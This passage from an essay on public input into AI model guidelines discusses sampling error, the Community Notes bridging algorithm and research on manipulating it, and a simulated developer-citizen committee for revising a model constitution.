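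The weak point is how the public's statements became principles. According to the paper's list of author contributions, the four people who designed the study also did this rewriting. They may have done it faithfully, but, as in OpenAI's 2025 survey, the participants didn't vote on the final wording. It is also unclear which principles reduced the bias. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

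The experiment has had little follow-up apart from the disability-rights principle mentioned earlier. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a much larger survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. It found that 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI and that 64% feared job losses. Those answers may guide the company's priorities, but they would be hard to turn into a criterion for judging a reply. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have given a standing sample of the public a vote on each revision.

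Sampling also measures small groups imprecisely, even when they have the best reason to complain. A random sample of 1,000 users gives a percentage for all users to within about 3 points. If 2% of users are blind, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and a percentage for that group could be off by 22 points. The other 980 may never have noticed that the chatbot's tables work badly with screen readers. If the developer recruits 300 blind users and reports their answers separately, the margin falls to about 6 points. But the developer has to know that the group matters before drawing the sample, and may need complaints to find that out.

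### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Under majority rule, even a perfect sample lets 51% of people overrule the rest. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. On 28 February 2022 the platform replaced simple majority rule with an algorithm based on agreement between raters who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the months before and after the change and finds less polarization afterwards, though other changes in the young programme may have contributed.

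The algorithm treats a rating as a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation for the rating it expects from rater u on note n:

expected rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across all raters and notes.
- i_u is how generous the rater usually is.
- i_n is how helpful the note seems to people whatever their viewpoint.
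- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The software estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. The resulting scale usually resembles political orientation. To be published, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass several other checks.

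A simplified example shows why a majority alone can't give a note a high score. In it, μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, and the raters form two camps, at −0.5 and +0.5 on the scale. If both camps rate a note helpful, every rating is 0.7 higher than the raters' usual level, so i_n is 0.7. If only the first camp rates it helpful, the values that fit are i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −1. The equation then gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The note's score stays at 0.2 even if the first camp supplies 90 of the 100 ratings, because the viewpoint term accounts for the extra support.

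The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each note:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average support left after subtracting the other terms in the equation. The note that both camps liked, with an r of 0.7, needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an r of 0.5 needs 36.

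### The price of waiting for agreement

Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed the main algorithm's other checks and estimated that a third would reach the threshold if they received more ratings like those they already had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta has adopted X's algorithm and reports publishing about 6%, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They also found that X's share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

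Coverage looks worse when researchers start from false posts instead of proposed notes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, identified dozens of posts on X with false claims about the 2026 American midterm elections and found that 93.1% of the claims had gone unflagged (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

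Some of these posts presumably had no proposed note, but a good note can fail too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

The notes that do appear seem useful. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62%. But when the raters can't agree, X leaves the post uncorrected, which benefits whoever wrote it. Editors who required agreement between opposing camps for every guideline change would likewise favour the existing text. They might never adopt a rule against racial abuse if one camp disliked it.

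### Manipulating the raters

A group too small to win a majority vote may still be able to block agreement. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest, more than 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they found helpful, no helpful note was published, even though these raters didn't coordinate. In a smaller test in which every honest rater rated every note, only 1.3% of the helpful notes went unpublished. A shortage of ratings may therefore explain much of the failure to publish helpful notes when all raters are honest.

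Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied the risk that a group could fake agreement. They estimated from real data that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold. Their analysis covered only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards. In response to the research, X added a check that recalculates each note's score from ratings it has requested from a random sample of contributors. A group can't easily get its members into this sample. If the recalculated score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays unpublished.

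Making notes easier to publish would make them harder to suppress but easier to promote through manipulation. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if it has stronger support, on several measures, than at least five notes already published. Added to X's existing system, the rule would have published 39% more notes. Randomly sampled raters liked these additions about as much as the notes that only X's system had published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%.

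A chatbot developer could adapt the method by asking both users who usually want more warmth and users who usually want less to rate each proposed edit. "Open with sympathy" would probably please only those who want more warmth, while "Offer sympathy when the user seems upset, and otherwise answer first" might please both groups.

However, the developer would have to look for the right divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a single scale of viewpoints to avoid overfitting. If the developer borrowed a political scale, students on the left and right who all wanted long explanations would look like a broad coalition. Users in a hurry might object on both sides, but the scale would not show that they were a separate camp.

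### A committee of developers and citizens

Ratings can show whether people like a sentence, but someone still has to write it and reconcile it with the rest of the text. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving that job to a joint committee of developers and citizens for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens could suggest provisions for the model's constitution or dispute existing ones, and the committee would decide.

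Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held 25 of the seats, and citizens drawn by lot held the other 25 for all 100 rounds. Each round brought 20 proposals for new provisions, and 5% of citizens reviewed existing provisions and could claim that people genuinely disagreed about one. The committee could deal with up to 20 items a round.

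Every proposal was either harmful or harmless, but the members couldn't see which. Honest members judged it correctly 85% of the time, while dishonest members voted the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal needed half the votes. The researchers then made some of the citizens bad actors, who used one of three strategies:

- Capture: they mostly proposed harmful provisions.
- Flooding: they disputed every provision they reviewed, whether or not anyone really disagreed about it.
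- Mixed: half of them did the first and half the second.

A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed as long as bad actors made up no more than 55% of citizens under the capture strategy, 65% under the mixed strategy and 80% under flooding. Above those limits, the median result can be misleading. With 60% bad actors and the capture strategy, the median run had 98% harmless provisions, but 27% of runs failed. Unlucky draws probably explain many of the failures, because a committee that started with too many dishonest members kept them for all 100 rounds.

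The 80% figure for flooding overstates how well the process worked, because a run could pass while hardly functioning. Averaged over all shares of bad actors, the flooding runs ended with 2,737 items in the queue, and only 40% of harmless proposals made it into the constitution.

Even when every citizen was honest, the queue averaged 465 items at the end, and 23% of harmless proposals hadn't been adopted. The 20 proposals each round used up the committee's whole capacity, so every claim of disagreement lengthened the queue. A committee that could handle about 25 items a round would probably have kept up. A company that invites the public to propose edits should estimate how many proposals will arrive before it decides how often the committee meets.

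### The honest half of the committee

The process could survive a dishonest majority of citizens because Beltoft and colleagues assumed all developers were honest. They then varied the developers' share of the seats. The table gives the median results when at least 75% of citizens were bad actors using the mixed strategy.

| Seats held by developers | Harmless share of adopted provisions |
|---|---|
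| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The voting rules explain the pattern. Suppose every citizen is dishonest. If citizens hold 25 of the 50 seats, they cast about 24 votes for a harmful provision, and the 25 honest developers add about 4 by mistake, so it passes with about 28 votes. If citizens hold only 13 seats, the provision gets about 18 votes and fails.

By this measure, a committee without any citizens does as well as possible. OpenAI's arrangement, in which only staff approve the Model Spec, would belong in the last row. But by the same arithmetic, if the citizens were all honest and the 25 developers all dishonest, a harmful provision would again get about 28 votes, while a harmless one would get about 23 and fail. The simulation is therefore evidence that a trustworthy half can protect a committee, but a country or company can't use it to decide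 which half to trust.

Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers 75% of the seats would reduce citizens' power. They also describe such public suggestions as largely "tokenism", a term from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation for consultation that doesn't bind those in charge. Their bad actors never coordinate, but a real campaign group could put all its effort into the one provision it cared about, as the Parents Television Council did with swearing.

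### Keeping the losing side's wording

The proposal's treatment of disagreement may be its most useful idea for other developers. Beltoft and colleagues would label each provision "settled", "contested" or "underdetermined". The last label is for questions the committee deliberately leaves open, such as a conflict between two countries' laws. A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a note of who proposed it and why.

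For a chatbot's guideline, the main wording might be "Acknowledge the user's feelings before giving advice", and the minority wording "Give the advice first, and offer sympathy only if the user asks for it". Opponents who want a provision labelled contested would have to show that the disagreement has survived an informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and is about values. If evidence could settle the question, the committee should get the evidence. The same committee would write both wordings, since a separate team might write the minority's badly.

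This record would give editors who wanted to reverse a change a ready draft and the old arguments against it, so they might notice they were about to repeat an oscillation. Outsiders could look for capture by checking whether one group's wording lost in version after version. A group can also lose repeatedly because its proposals are bad, so this pattern would be a reason to investigate, not proof of capture.

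The drawback is that a judge model usually has to return one verdict. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present both positions, use the main wording by default and offer the other as an option, or refer the matter to a person. Offering an option works well for warmth, which users can already adjust, but less well for a rule about abuse, where one user's setting affects someone else.

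### Can someone capture the choice of judges?

A common objection is that these methods only move the problem, since whoever picks the jury, the sample or the committee can pick people who will agree with them. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. Beltoft and colleagues also concede that someone has to design their procedure before anyone can be authorised to design it.

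The objection is correct, but it also applies to user complaints. Somebody designed the feedback button, and the people with the most time or anger submitted most of the complaints. A company can't avoid choosing its judges, so what matters in practice is whether outsiders can see and contest the choice. A description such as "five religious jurors and seven others" is short enough for anyone to dispute, but a chatbot's users can't contest 2,980 complaints they have never seen.

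This advantage depends on organisations disclosing the make-up of their juries. Gordon and colleagues recommend this disclosure, and also recommend letting the public try out different juries. They compare the debate that could follow to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side has excluded jurors on improper grounds.

A developer should also publish the jury's composition in advance, so that it can't fit the jury to the case. In the example of the comment about prayer, a developer who had already seen both averages could get either verdict by choosing four religious jurors or five. Gordon and colleagues also allow juries that change with the subject, such as one with more women for comments about women. That may be fairer, but it gives the developer a new choice for every subject, so the developer should publish those rules in advance too.

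The developer can also measure how much the choice of jury matters by having several defensible juries judge the same batch of replies. If only 2% of verdicts differ between juries, capturing the jury would achieve little. If 30% differ, the jury's composition is a major policy decision, and the developer should defend it as one.

Drawing names by lot makes it harder to choose sympathetic judges, although someone still decides who is in the pool. In a fair draw, a faction with 30% of the population has less than a 2% chance of getting a majority of 25 seats. In the simulation, the damage from an unlucky draw lasted for the whole run, and replacing the members every year would limit it. Combining methods also helps. X uses a random sample to check agreement across divides, so a group has to get past both the sampling and the agreement test.

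None of these precautions controls which proposals reach the judges. DiResta found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Human raters still decide which notes to publish, but they can choose only from those already written. A developer that drafts every proposed edit to its guideline likewise controls the jury's options, however fairly it chooses the jury. It could give up some of that control by promising to put any outside draft with, say, 500 supporters before the judges. Organised complainers could then get an edit considered without also deciding whether to adopt it.
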